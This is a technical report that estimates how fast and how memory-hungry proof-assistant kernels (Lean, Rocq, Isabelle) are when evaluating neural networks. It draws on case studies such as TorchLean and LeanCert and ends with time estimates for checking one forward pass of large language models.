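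A Lean user has reported that a single inequality between rational numbers takes tens of milliseconds, which would allow 10 to 100 of them per second. This is anecdotal, but data from the Lean Kernel Arena make it plausible. According to the arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the export of mathlib has 112.1 million lines and the official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes, or about 55,000 lines per second. The export format gives every node of every expression its own line, so a proof about two specific fractions needs lines for the numerals, the definitions behind the overloaded symbols and the names of the lemmas used. If this adds 100 to 1,000 lines per operation, the kernel needs 2 to 18 ms to check it. The tactic has to find the proof first, which adds to the total.

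A faster checker can help more here than with the matrix product, because a long series of small proofs resembles a library. At nano-lean's speed on mathlib, about 1.8 million lines per second, it could check between 1,800 and 18,000 operations per second. The tactic would still need time to produce each proof, unless a specialised program wrote the proof terms directly.

Proof by computation keeps the proof short. The church-numerals test fits in 227 lines, although its reduction takes thousands of steps, and the kernel discards most intermediate terms after using them. Separate proofs of each operation don't depend on how well a kernel evaluates terms, several machines can check them in parallel, and a failed step is easy to locate. But they take milliseconds per operation, so they are practical only when there are few operations to prove.

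### Throughputs

The table gives low, middle and high estimates of speed on a single processor core, in multiply-adds per second. The middle value is the geometric mean of the other two, rounded to one digit. The first row counts each rational inequality as one multiply-add, and its high value is based only on the official kernel's checking time. For compiled evaluation in Lean, the low value comes from the mathlib example and the high value is the speed assumed for plain compiled loops. In every row, computing bounds instead of exact values takes at least twice as many multiply-adds.

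| Method | Low | Middle | High | Trusted components, besides the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proof for each operation, Lean | 10 | 70 | 500 | Kernel |
| Kernel reduction, official Lean kernel | 8,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | Kernel, including its built-in natural-number arithmetic |
| Kernel reduction, fastest Lean checker on the matrix product | 20,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 | That checker in place of the official kernel |
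| Bytecode with emulated floats, Rocq | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | Kernel, including its virtual machine |
| Bytecode with hardware floats, Rocq | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | As above, plus the axioms about floating-point operations |
| Native compilation with hardware floats, Rocq | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million | Kernel, floating-point axioms, code generator and OCaml compiler |
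| Compiled evaluation, Lean | 17,000 | 4 million | 1 billion | Kernel, Lean's compiler and runtime, and the compiler that produces the machine code |

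## Memory: what one weight costs as a logical term

A graphics processor stores a matrix as a plain run of numbers in a known format, so each weight takes one or two bytes. A kernel stores each weight as a term, which is a tree of small linked objects, each carrying extra information that the kernel uses to check and compare terms. A one-byte weight stored this way can take more than a hundred bytes.

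### The parts of a term

According to Lean's documentation, an expression is built from several kinds of node. A `const` node names an existing definition, a `lit` node holds a number or a string, and an `app` node applies a function to one argument, so `f x y` needs two `app` nodes. Every node also stores 64 bits of cached data: a 32-bit hash, 8 bits for the approximate depth, four one-bit flags and 20 bits about bound variables. *Implementing Expressions*, part of a guide to writing a Lean kernel, explains that storing the hashes lets the kernel compute the hash of `f x` from those of `f` and `x`, without walking through both subterms again.

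Each of these objects has an 8-byte header and an 8-byte pointer for each field, according to the source code in docs.rs' *lean-rs-sys 0.1.4*, a Rust library that mirrors Lean's C header file. The header includes a type tag and a reference count, which Lean uses to free memory, as The Lean Language Reference's *Reference Counting* describes. Small numbers need no object of their own, because Lean can store them in place of the pointer and set the lowest bit to 1 to mark them, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Boxing*.

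An `app` node therefore takes 32 bytes: 8 for the header, 16 for two pointers and 8 for the cached data. A list of integers is a chain of cells, each of which applies `List.cons` to the element type, a value and the rest of the list. For the weight −3, one cell consists of:

```
app (List.cons Int) w          32 bytes
app (List.cons Int w) tail     32 bytes
app Int.negSucc (lit 2)        32 bytes   the value w = −3
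lit node                       24 bytes
natural number 2               16 bytes
                              136 bytes
```

All cells share the term `List.cons Int`, so it adds nothing per weight.

Because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, a program that writes the term can also build `List.cons Int w` once for each value and share it among all the cells that need it. Each further weight then adds a single `app` node, or 32 bytes. This also works for 16-bit weights, whose 65,536 possible values take 6.8 MB, a small amount for a large model.

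Rational numbers take more memory. In Lean, a rational consists of a numerator, a denominator, a proof that the denominator is not zero and a proof that the fraction is in lowest terms. Applying the constructor to these four parts takes 128 bytes, the numerator 72, the denominator 40 and the list cell 64, for a total of 304 bytes. This total excludes the proofs, which all the fractions can share if they have the same denominator and the kernel confirms lowest terms by computation. Writing the weight in ordinary notation, as `-3/8`, raises the total to 432 bytes because the overloaded symbols add more nodes.

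Rocq's figures are similar, because OCaml also gives each object an 8-byte header and 8 bytes per field. By a hand count, a list cell takes 56 bytes as a Rocq term. Rocq's standard integers store each binary digit as a separate constructor, at 40 bytes per digit, so an 8-bit weight in a list takes about 336 bytes. The same weight takes 72 bytes with Rocq's built-in 63-bit integers.

### Packed integers and arrays

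Lean's kernel represents a large natural number as one literal, however many digits it has. Joachim Breitner used this in 2024 for proofs about finite algebraic structures, whose multiplication tables the kernel has to consult repeatedly. He explained in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion that the kernel has no efficient arrays and that lists are wasteful. His solution was to encode a table with entries t₀, t₁, t₂, … below n as

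T = Σᵢ tᵢ · nⁱ,

so that entry i is ⌊T/nⁱ⌋ mod n. For example, the entries 2, 0, 1 with n = 3 give T = 2 + 0 + 9 = 11, and the last entry is ⌊11/9⌋ mod 3 = 1. A tool called memoFinOp, which another Zulip Chat Archive post announces, builds such tables automatically.

With n = 256 and an offset of 128 for the sign, an 8-bit weight takes one byte. But each division copies the part of the number above the chosen entry, so one huge literal is slow to read. Reading a 768 by 768 matrix one entry at a time copies about 174 GB if the whole matrix is one number, but 226 MB if each row is a separate number. Separate rows add about 128 bytes of overhead each, which raises storage only to 1.2 bytes per weight. Kyle Miller suggested using one natural number per row in a July 2025 Zulip Chat Archive discussion about loading large data into Lean. The user who asked was splitting a long list into 100 parts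 because processing time seemed to grow quadratically. Miller suspected that the slowdown came from elaboration, the stage that turns source text into terms before the kernel checks them.

Packing could also speed up the arithmetic. Take the weights (2, 3) and the inputs (5, 4), and write them in base 100 with the inputs in reverse order:

```
(2 + 3·100) · (4 + 5·100) = 302 · 504 = 15 22 08
```

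The middle digit, 22, is the dot product 2·5 + 3·4, computed with one built-in multiplication. Each digit must hold the largest possible sum, which needs 26 bits for 768 products of 8-bit numbers, so a weight now takes 3.4 bytes with overhead. Each of the two packed numbers is 312 machine words long, and multiplying them should take well under a millisecond. Computing the same dot product one multiply-add at a time takes 26 ms at 30,000 multiply-adds per second, the middle estimate for the official kernel. The kernel would still have to pack the activations, but only once per layer. Nobody seems to have published a benchmark of this method on a neural network.

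In compiled Lean programs, a byte array has a 24-byte header followed by one byte per element, and a general-purpose array holds 8-byte pointers, or small numbers in their place. Only compiled evaluation benefits from these layouts. The kernel represents an array as a wrapper around a list, and a byte as a number inside several more wrappers, so a byte array takes at least as much memory there as a list of integers. Rocq's kernel has a primitive array type that uses 8 bytes per element for 63-bit integers, or up to 24 if the array is part of a term and its values are not shared.

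### Comparison with measured memory

The sizes derived above leave out the memory allocator and any tables the kernel builds while it works. The mathlib test in the Lean Kernel Arena gives a rough idea of how much these add. The 112.1 million lines of the export file, roughly one per expression node, take up 5.9 GB. The official kernel needs 9.9 GB to check it and nano-lean 5.0 GB:

```
export file        5.9 GB / 112.1 million ≈ 53 bytes per line
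official kernel    9.9 GB / 112.1 million ≈ 88 bytes per line
nano-lean          5.0 GB / 112.1 million ≈ 45 bytes per line
```

So 45 to 88 bytes is a more realistic estimate than 32 for a node in a working kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's other results range from 13.4 GB for a checker written in Haskell down to 2.5 GB for kefir. Kefir's total is 22 bytes per line, which is less than the size of one of Lean's own `app` nodes. A checker can use this little memory by replacing 8-byte pointers with 4-byte indices, or by dropping proofs it has finished with.

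These averages come from mathlib, a mathematics library that contains few long lists of numbers. They apply to weights only because a list cell consists of the same kinds of node. They are also a poor guide to long calculations, because the official kernel starts each of mathlib's many declarations with empty caches.

The matrix product over GF(3) is a better guide to calculations, and its memory use is far worse. The file is 782 KB, but the official kernel needs 3.5 GB to check it, nearly 4,500 times as much, according to its results page in the Lean Kernel Arena. A trivial test takes about 92 MB. An independent checker needs 4.0 GB for the matrix product, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, so the high memory use isn't specific to the official kernel. If the matrices have 24 to 65 rows, the range derived earlier from beta steps, the official kernel uses 12 to 250 KB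 per multiply-add, probably because it stores intermediate terms and their reduced forms in case they occur again.

The church-numerals test supports the same conclusion. Kiota's page implies that the official kernel needs about 104 MB for it, 12 MB more than for a trivial file. The extra 12 MB, spread over 14,520 to 29,040 beta steps, comes to 400 to 800 bytes per step, or 4 to 80 KB per multiply-add if each takes 10 to 100 steps. Not every calculation uses memory at this rate. The official kernel spends 14.2 s on the test loop-unfolded-once-bad and needs only 104 MB. But a forward pass needs about one multiply-add per weight, so if the kernel does it in a single declaration and keeps the intermediate terms, they could take a hundred or more times as much memory as even the bulkiest list of weights. Checking the network in smaller declarations would let the kernel clear its caches between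 them.

### Reading the weights back

To reach entry 200 of a list, the kernel has to pass the 200 entries before it. In *Faster Nat-indexed data structure for kernel reduction*, Breitner (2024) measured list lookup against lookup in a binary tree, where each step discards half of the remaining entries. In his test, the kernel looks up every entry of a list of numbers and confirms its value. The last column shows a tree lookup he wrote directly with Lean's primitive recursion, which avoids the overhead of translated recursive definitions.

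| Entries | List | Tree | Tree, primitive recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.010 s | 0.011 s | 0.007 s |
| 64 | 0.120 s | 0.054 s | 0.039 s |
| 256 | 1.828 s | 0.328 s | 0.265 s |

For 256 entries, the list lookups pass 32,640 entries in total, taking 56 microseconds per entry, or about 18,000 entries per second. This rate is within the range estimated earlier for multiply-adds in the official kernel. Each level of the tree takes longer, about 180 microseconds, because the kernel has to compare indices.

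The tree needs more memory because each node has an index, a value and two subtrees. As a term, a node takes at least 168 bytes, even if equal weights share their values. The extra memory would be wasted on matrix multiplication, since a dot product uses the weights in order and can read them straight from the list. Trees are useful where the computation has to look up a position it has only just determined, as in the embedding table or the choice of experts. At Breitner's speeds, finding the last of GPT-2's 50,257 embedding rows would take 2.8 s in a list of rows and about 3 ms in a tree.

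In the same thread, Mario Carneiro replaced the computation with an explicit proof that applies a lemma once for every list entry passed. On his machine, this version took 0.93 s, against 3.30 s for the list lookup, but it uses more memory. Each application of the lemma has five arguments and therefore up to 160 bytes of `app` nodes, so the proof for 256 entries takes up to 5 MB, or 20 KB per entry.

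### Exact fractions get longer

The weights stay the same size throughout a forward pass, but exact activations do not. The following network has one neuron per layer, and its weights, biases and input are all multiples of 1/8. The last column shows bounds rounded outwards to multiples of 1/64.

| Layer | Exact value | Bits after the binary point | Bounds in 64ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7/8 | 3 | 56 to 56 |
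| 1: (5/8)x + 1/8 | 43/64 | 6 | 43 to 43 |
| 2: (7/8)x + 1/8 | 365/512 | 9 | 45 to 46 |
| 3: (3/8)x + 1/8 | 1607/4096 | 12 | 24 to 26 |

Each layer adds three bits to the exact value, as many as the weight has. The rounded bounds stay at six bits, but they give a final interval 1/32 wide, from 24/64 to 26/64, while the exact calculation gives a single number.

Growth of a few bits per layer would be manageable, but multiplying activations together makes numbers grow much faster. If attention used its raw scores without the softmax, each score would be twice as long as the activations it comes from, and multiplying it by a value would make the result three times as long as those activations. Twelve such blocks would turn 16 bits into 16 · 3¹² ≈ 8.5 million bits, or about 1 MB for every number. Sums of fractions with unrelated denominators also grow quickly. For example, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 is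 71/105, and a layer may add thousands of terms.

Outward rounding limits the number of bits in each bound, but the intervals widen from layer to layer. If the absolute values of the weights in a row sum to S, inputs with intervals of width d can give an output interval of width S · d, plus up to two units for rounding. In GPT-2 small, a value passes through four matrices per block, or 48 in total. With S = 16, the initial rounding error could grow by a factor of 16⁴⁸ = 2¹⁹², and each bound would need 192 extra bits, or 24 bytes, to compensate. This is the worst case for the matrices alone, and normalisation can magnify errors too. Still, a few dozen bytes per activation are easy to store, because a forward pass for one token has far fewer activations than weights.

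### When proofs grow faster than the computation

All these figures are based on memory growing in proportion to the amount of data or the number of steps, but in some proof tools it grows much faster. *A Performant Prototype Rewriting Primitive for Coq* (Gross, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) reports a case from Fiat Cryptography, a project that generates verified code for arithmetic on very large integers. The code splits each integer into machine words called limbs. With Rocq's `setoid_rewrite` tactic, which simplifies an expression by replacing parts of it with equal ones, the task took 100 seconds for one limb, 10 minutes for two and 3.5 hours for three. At four limbs it ran out of memory after using more than 60 GB. A more efficient tactic managed four limbs in 70 minutes, but by extrapolation 17 limbs, the paper's largest real example, would take over a thousand times the age of the universe.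 Lean was about 30 per cent faster than `setoid_rewrite` on one limb but had not finished two after four hours.

These failures occurred in tactics that search for places to rewrite and write out a proof of every replacement, so they don't measure the speed or memory use of kernel reduction. The tactics fail partly because their proofs get large. To turn f(f(x)) into g(g(x)), such a tactic first proves f(f(x)) = f(g(x)) and then f(g(x)) = g(g(x)), so g(x) appears three times. In a long program, every step repeats most of the expression, so the proof grows with the square of the program's length.

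Proofs about programs usually avoid repeating a value by naming it with a `let` binder. Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine*, found that all existing rewriting methods that produce proofs take at least quadratic time in the number of binders. In one of their benchmarks, the final check took a second at about 250 binders. GPT-2 small computes roughly 217,000 intermediate values for one token. With a binder for each, the same quadratic growth would make the check take about nine days. Lean also has a hard limit of 1,048,575 bound variables, because each node reserves 20 bits for them. Gabriel Ebner mentioned this number in a 2022 Zulip Chat Archive discussion as an improvement on the earlier 65,535. The dense 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million intermediate values per token, so one binder for each would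 exceed the limit, but a formalisation can stay far below it by naming whole vectors instead of single numbers.

Gross and colleagues' solution was proof by computation. They wrote a rewriting program in Rocq, proved it correct once, and let the kernel run it, which took less than four minutes for code that handles 521-bit numbers on 32-bit machines. They also extrapolate, "wildly" by their own account, that verifying a large language model would take 10¹² to 10¹³ lines of proof. For that estimate they count every parameter as a line of code that needs its own lines of proof, although in a proof by computation the weights are only data.

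### Bytes per weight

The table gives the memory for one 8-bit weight in a row of 768, without the kernel's caches and intermediate terms.

| Representation | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 1 |
| Lean kernel: list of rationals, ordinary notation | 432 |
| Lean kernel: list of rationals, constructor form | 304 |
| Lean kernel: binary tree, equal values shared | 168 |
| Lean kernel: list of integer literals | 136 |
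| Lean kernel: list of integer literals, equal values shared | 32 (45 to 88 by comparison with mathlib) |
| Lean kernel: one packed integer per row, digits wide enough for dot products | 3.4 |
| Lean kernel: one packed integer per row, 8-bit digits | 1.2 |
| Lean, compiled: list of small integers | 24 |
| Lean, compiled: general-purpose array | 8 |
| Lean, compiled: byte array | 1 |
| Rocq: list of standard integers | 336 |
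| Rocq: list of 63-bit integers | 72 |
| Rocq: primitive array of 63-bit integers | 8 to 24 |

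## Case studies: small networks run or checked in proof assistants

Several small networks have already been implemented in proof assistants. A proof assistant is also a programming environment, so it can run a network or compute bounds for it without the kernel doing any of the arithmetic. In most of the cases below, the kernel checked general theorems about networks and another program did the calculations, so few of the published running times measure computation in a kernel.

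### Two classifiers in Isabelle

In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2025) import trained networks into Isabelle from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of Google's machine-learning framework. TensorFlow.js saves a network's structure in a text file and its weights in a binary file. A new Isabelle command reads both files, defines the network as a list of layers and proves that the definition meets the requirements of the formal model.

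Compass, the smaller of the two examples, takes the nine pixels of a 3 by 3 image and has three hidden neurons and four outputs, one for each diagonal compass direction. It needs 39 multiply-adds, not counting the biases. Isabelle proves that the network classifies four sample images correctly and that its outputs on four test inputs match TensorFlow's to within 0.001.

The tolerance is there because TensorFlow computes with 32-bit floats, while the Isabelle network works over the real numbers and has fractions as weights. These fractions come from rounded decimals, so the theorems are about a network with slightly different weights from the trained one. For example, one weight in the documentation is −4.7318925857543945, but the exact 32-bit value is −4.73189258575439453125. The difference of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ is harmless here, and importing the weights as integers divided by powers of two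 would avoid it.

The other example decides whether a 2 by 2 greyscale image contains a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has four inputs, 16 hidden neurons and three outputs, and needs 112 multiply-adds. Each hidden neuron outputs 0 if its weighted sum is zero or less, and 1 otherwise. Brucker and Stell prove that the whole network equals a short formula, for any four real numbers as inputs. The formula computes

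y = 2 · (x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀)

and compares y with eight thresholds:

| Value of y | Output |
|---|---|
| above 5 and up to 7, or above 23 and up to 25 | [0, 1, 0] |
| above 9 and up to 11, or above 19 and up to 21 | [0, 0, 1] |
| anything else | [1, 0, 0] |

If the inputs list the image row by row, starting with x₃, these outputs mean a horizontal line, a vertical line and no line. The formula makes region claims easy to prove. One of the theorems covers all images in which the first two pixels are between 0.96 and 1 (black) and the last two between 0 (white) and 0.04:

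```
smallest y = 2 · (0.96 + 2·0.96)             = 5.76
largest y  = 2 · (1 + 2·1 + 4·0.04 + 8·0.04) = 6.96
```

Both values lie between 5 and 7, so the network classifies every such image as a horizontal line. If the pixels could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.04, y could reach 7.2 and the claim would be false.

The formula also makes it easy to find images that the network misclassifies. A white image with a single grey pixel, x₁ = 0.75, gives y = 6, so the network classifies it as a horizontal line. Brucker and Stell show a similar failure, in which the network classifies an image as a line although one of the pixels is almost white.

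A theorem about all possible inputs is stronger than a theorem about one region, but this method of proof does not scale to large networks. The trained network happens to depend on a single weighted sum, so its eight thresholds divide the inputs into only nine ranges. Sixteen such neurons with unrelated weights could divide a four-dimensional input space into as many as 2,517 regions, and the 128 hidden neurons of the 784-128-10 digit classifier could produce as many as 2¹²⁸. Bound propagation avoids this growth because it computes one pair of limits per neuron.

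Isabelle can do the arithmetic in several ways. Before an import, Brucker and Stell set their package to a mode named `eval`, after Isabelle's method of running generated code. Afterwards they switch to `nbe` (normalisation by evaluation), which also runs generated code but accepts terms that contain variables. The package also has a proof method that computes a layer's output with the simplifier, Isabelle's tool for rewriting terms. Every step the simplifier takes passes through the kernel.

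The published document prints the theorems without their proofs, so it does not show which method proved each one. But the formula for the line classifier contains variables and is in simplified form. Rewriting produces formulas like this, whereas running a program on specific numbers cannot, so the kernel most likely did the arithmetic for this theorem. In Lean, proving 112 multiply-adds separately would take between 0.2 and 11 seconds at the rates estimated earlier, and Isabelle's simplifier works in a broadly similar way.

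### LeanCert: a choice between kernel and compiled code

LeanCert, a Lean library for proving numerical bounds, lets users choose whether the kernel or compiled code does the arithmetic. Untrusted code searches for a certificate, and a checker that has been proved sound must then return `true`. By default, LeanCert runs the checker as compiled code with `native_decide`. In kernel mode, it uses kernel reduction and never falls back on compiled code. An automatic mode tries the kernel first and reports if it had to switch to compiled code.

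According to LeanCert's documentation, which gives no timings, kernel-only checking may be "substantially more expensive". The middle estimates for Lean, 30,000 multiply-adds per second in the kernel and 4 million in compiled code, suggest a slowdown of about 130 times. The actual slowdown depends on whether LeanCert represents its numbers as rationals or dyadic fractions. The library supports the functions that a transformer's layers need: exponentials for softmax, square roots for normalisation, sines and cosines for position encoding, and the error function for feed-forward layers.

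Its example network is tiny. In LeanCert's *Neural Network Verification Example*, the first layer computes x − y and x + y, a ReLU follows, and the second layer adds the two results, for six multiply-adds in all. The theorem covers all real inputs within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.5), and the bounds are easy to work out by hand:

```
x − y:   −0.2 to 0.2    after the ReLU: 0 to 0.2
x + y:    0.8 to 1.2    after the ReLU: 0.8 to 1.2
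output:   0.8 to 1.4
```

A comment in the file describes the output as 2x, which is correct only when x is at least as large as y. Otherwise, the output is x + y. The mistake does not affect the theorem, because the kernel ignores comments, but it could mislead readers about which function the theorem describes.

The theorem states that the output lies in the interval LeanCert computes, without giving the interval's endpoints as numbers. The theorem follows from a general soundness theorem, so the kernel can accept it without doing any of the network's arithmetic. A theorem with numerical endpoints would require a calculation. Those endpoints would have to be slightly wider than 0.8 and 1.4, because the example rounds 0.4 and 0.6 outwards to dyadic fractions with a precision of 2⁻⁵³.

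The upper limit of 1.4 is too high. To reach it, x − y would have to be 0.2 while x + y is 1.2, which requires x = 0.7, outside the region. The largest output the network can actually produce is 1.2. Affine bounds reduce such errors by bounding each neuron with a linear expression in the inputs instead of a fixed number. For any u between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(u) is at most u/2 + 0.1, so the output is at most

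(x − y)/2 + 0.1 + (x + y) = 1.5x + 0.5y + 0.1 ≤ 1.3.

This removes half the error, because x now appears in one expression and can't take two different values at once. Treating x ≥ y and x < y as separate cases gives the exact limit of 1.2, but each neuron split this way can double the number of cases.

### Handwritten digits in TorchLean

George and colleagues tested interval and affine bounds on a larger network in TorchLean, their Lean library. They used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and followed the format of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. A Python script exports the network and the claims to be proved. A Lean program then computes the bounds and outputs "safe" if they are tight enough to prove the claim, and "unknown" otherwise. The last two rows of the table give results from an external optimiser for comparison.

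| Program | Bounds | Claims established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Interval | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Affine | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Affine, with imported slopes for the ReLU bounds | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External optimiser, on a CPU | Affine, optimised | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External optimiser, on a GPU | Affine, optimised | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The interval bounds were too loose to prove any of the claims. Importing better slopes from an optimiser saved time but did not help prove any more of them. George and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to looser bounds in the middle layers and to the lack of case splits. They accept the external optimiser's results only after Lean has replayed its bounds.

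Lean's kernel did none of this arithmetic, because the Lean program used 64-bit `Float` numbers. External code carries out operations on these numbers, and the logic contains no definition for the kernel to unfold, so the kernel can't even check by reduction that 0.5 + 0.25 is 0.75. The modified Coq of Bertholon and colleagues, with its hardware floats, does not have this limitation.

George and colleagues call the results in the Lean rows "Lean-verified". The library's current documentation, TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, sets a stricter standard. An executable checker's acceptance of a certificate is, by itself, only a reported result. A guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem and its assumptions, and a Lean proof requires kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate. The MNIST runs do not include that evidence.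 A strict proof would also have to account for rounding in the 64-bit arithmetic.

George and colleagues do not give the network's size. A common network in this benchmark has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. At that size, interval bounds for 30 regions would take 16 million multiply-adds, or 32 million if the program handles positive and negative weights separately. If the 6.05 seconds cover all 30 claims, the program performed 2.7 to 5.3 million multiply-adds per second, close to the middle estimate for compiled evaluation in Lean. Lean's official kernel would need about nine minutes for 16 million multiply-adds.

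The kernel could more easily handle another of TorchLean's examples, a linear classifier for 8 by 8 images of digits with 64 inputs and ten outputs. It classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 images, a Lean checker confirms that the prediction stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 0.02. The check takes 0.032 ms per image on average and at most 0.057 ms. Recomputing all the bounds takes 1,280 multiply-adds per image, so a checker that does this in 0.032 ms performs 40 million per second, much faster than kernel reduction. With dyadic fractions as weights, the kernel would need about 43 ms per image, or 15 seconds for the whole test set.

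At least 31 correctly classified images have no certificate, but some of these may be robust. The check requires the lowest possible score of the predicted class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class, even if those two scores can't occur for the same image. Suppose the scores of two classes are 5a + 1 and 5a, with a between −0.2 and 0.2. The first score is always higher by 1, but it ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1, so the ranges overlap and the check fails. Bounding the difference between the scores instead solves this, and for a linear classifier the bound is exact.

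### A search with bit-level floats

Because the kernel can't see inside Lean's built-in floats, George and colleagues wrote their own definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean. It works on the individual bits and covers infinities, invalid results and the two signed zeros. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5, for example, becomes a calculation with integers:

```
1.5            =          12,582,912 · 2⁻²³
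2.5            =          10,485,760 · 2⁻²²
product        = 131,941,395,333,120 · 2⁻⁴⁵
cut to 24 bits =          15,728,640 · 2⁻²² = 3.75
```

The paper also proves that, as long as no value overflows or becomes invalid, each basic operation gives the exact result rounded to 32 bits. The floating-point model is defined in ordinary Lean code, so Lean's proof kernel could in principle evaluate it. The paper uses the word "kernel" for both this model and routines that run on a graphics processor, but neither is Lean's proof kernel.

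TorchLean's longest published running time comes from a program that uses these bit-level floats. The program helps design a neural controller for a physical system, along with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must decrease over time to show that the system is stable. It searches for states that violate the required condition, so that the networks can be corrected. George and colleagues ran the same search in Python and TorchLean, with the same starting weights, networks 100 neurons wide, ten candidate states and one gradient step. Python took about 0.015 s, and nine of the ten candidates ended with a positive loss, which indicates a violation. TorchLean took about 1,212 s, and seven candidates ended with a positive loss.

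Lean ran the search as a program outside the kernel, so the ratio of about 80,000 does not measure how much slower a kernel is than ordinary code. The search looks for counterexamples and does not prove anything. TorchLean separately computed an upper bound of 0.1869 on the loss over a small region.

The ratio is too large for emulated floating point alone to explain. Suppose the controller and the Lyapunov function each have two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A gradient step for ten candidates, followed by another evaluation, would take somewhat less than a million multiply-adds, so TorchLean would be performing about 700 per second. Even the low estimate for kernel reduction, which is normally much slower than running a program, is more than ten times that rate. Bertholon and colleagues found that emulated floats in Coq are slower by a factor of about a thousand, which leaves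 a factor of 80 to explain. Part of it may come from the deferred computations that TorchLean's tensors can accumulate. A better implementation could therefore be much faster without any change to Lean.

### General theorems about transformers

TorchLean also contains theorems about transformers that apply to models of any size because they do not involve specific weights. One concerns FlashAttention, which computes attention in small tiles so that the graphics processor never has to store the full table of scores. George and colleagues prove that their formal FlashAttention operator gives the same result as standard attention with a mask. In the simplified version they print, the operator ignores the tile sizes and is defined as standard attention, so Lean's kernel only has to unfold one definition to check that the two are equal. This check takes no arithmetic and is equally quick for a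 toy network and a model with billions of parameters. But the theorem does not verify any program that runs on a graphics processor.

According to its documentation, the current version of TorchLean also includes a theorem that bounds the rounding error of the softmax inside FlashAttention. This softmax processes the scores in pieces, keeping a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales the sum whenever the maximum increases. Another theorem bounds the rounding error of a whole transformer block, given bounds on the weights and on the exact values at each stage.

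Such a theorem could connect a proof about exact arithmetic to the floating-point model that people run, but someone would still have to show that a specific model satisfies its assumptions. A typical assumption limits the sum of the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix. Checking this takes one addition per weight, so for a dense model it takes about as many operations as a forward pass for one token. The check has to be done only once per model, not for every token.

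TorchLean includes a GPT-style example that runs, but its proofs of gradient correctness do not cover full GPT models or transformer blocks with a causal mask. The library can also import a computation graph from PyTorch or JAX and check its structure and types. According to its documentation, this does not prove that the graph matches the original Python program.

### The networks compared

The table lists the networks in this section and the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass of each. George and colleagues also cite work in Coq on activation functions, a verified converter for trained networks, and guarantees about error rates.

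| Network | Size | Multiply-adds | Numbers | Result | Time | What did the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanCert example | 2-2-1 | 6 | Dyadic intervals | Output bounds for one region | Not reported | Not needed for the theorem as stated |
| Compass, Isabelle | 9-3-4 | 39 | Fractions | Four images classified correctly | Not reported | Generated code or the simplifier |
| Line classifier, Isabelle | 4-16-3 | 112 | Fractions | Formula for all inputs, four region claims | Not reported | Most likely the simplifier, through the kernel |
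| Linear digit classifier, TorchLean | 64-10 | 640 | Probably runtime floats | 318 of 360 images certified | 0.032 ms per image | Lean program outside the kernel |
| MNIST network, TorchLean | 784 inputs, other layers not given | Unknown | 64-bit runtime floats | 0 of 30 claims with interval bounds, 6 with affine bounds | 6.05 s and 22.60 s | Lean program outside the kernel |
| Controller search, TorchLean | 100 neurons wide | Unknown | Bit-level 32-bit floats | Seven possible violations, no theorem | 1,212 s | Lean program outside the kernel |

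Of these networks, Brucker and Stell's line classifier, with 131 parameters and 112 multiply-adds, is most likely the largest whose arithmetic a kernel itself performed. The 784-128-10 digit classifier needs about 900 times as many multiply-adds for one image. GPT-2 small needs 1.1 million times as many as the line classifier for one token, and Mistral Large 4 needs about 460 million times as many.

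Kernel speed doesn't explain why the largest example is so small. At the middle estimate, Lean's kernel would finish 112 multiply-adds in about 4 ms and could evaluate the 784-128-10 classifier on one image in a few seconds.

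## The estimate: one kernel-checked forward pass at frontier scale

Dividing a network's multiply-adds by the speed of Lean's kernel gave a few seconds for the digit classifier. The same division works for a model with billions of parameters, provided that the kernel neither slows down nor runs out of memory on the way. The cost model has three parts:

```
time   = multiply-adds / throughput
memory = weights touched × bytes per weight
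price  = hours × hourly rate of a machine with enough memory
```

The weights touched are the ones the calculation reads. For one token in a mixture-of-experts model, these are the active parameters.

The base case is a single-input claim about one token in a short context, which the official Lean kernel checks by reduction. The claim takes the keys and values of any earlier tokens as given. The network uses integers, and its definition includes the rounding and a lookup table for the exponential, so the kernel computes one number per value instead of a lower and an upper bound.

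### Time on one core

The table applies the low, middle and high speeds of the official kernel to the four reference models.

| Model | 8,000 multiply-adds per second | 30,000 per second | 150,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-10 digit classifier | 13 s | 3.4 s | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 hours | 69 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Dense 8-billion model | 12 days | 3.1 days | 15 hours |
| Mistral Large 4 | 75 days | 20 days | 4.0 days |

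For Mistral Large 4, the middle figure is

```
52,000,000,000 / 30,000 ≈ 1,733,000 s ≈ 481 hours ≈ 20 days
```

Twenty days is long but not absurd. Large software projects routinely use more processor time than that. The choice of checking method matters much more than the uncertainty about any one method, as the times for the same token show:

| Method | Low speed | Middle | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
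| Separate proof for each operation, Lean | 165 years | 24 years | 3.3 years |
| Kernel reduction, official Lean kernel | 75 days | 20 days | 4.0 days |
| Kernel reduction, fastest Lean checker on the matrix product | 30 days | 7.5 days | 40 hours |
| Bytecode with emulated floats, Rocq | 6.0 days | 2.0 days | 14 hours |
| Bytecode with hardware floats, Rocq | 14 hours | 4.8 hours | 87 minutes |
| Native compilation with hardware floats, Rocq | 87 minutes | 29 minutes | 9 minutes |
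| Compiled evaluation, Lean | 35 days | 3.6 hours | 52 s |

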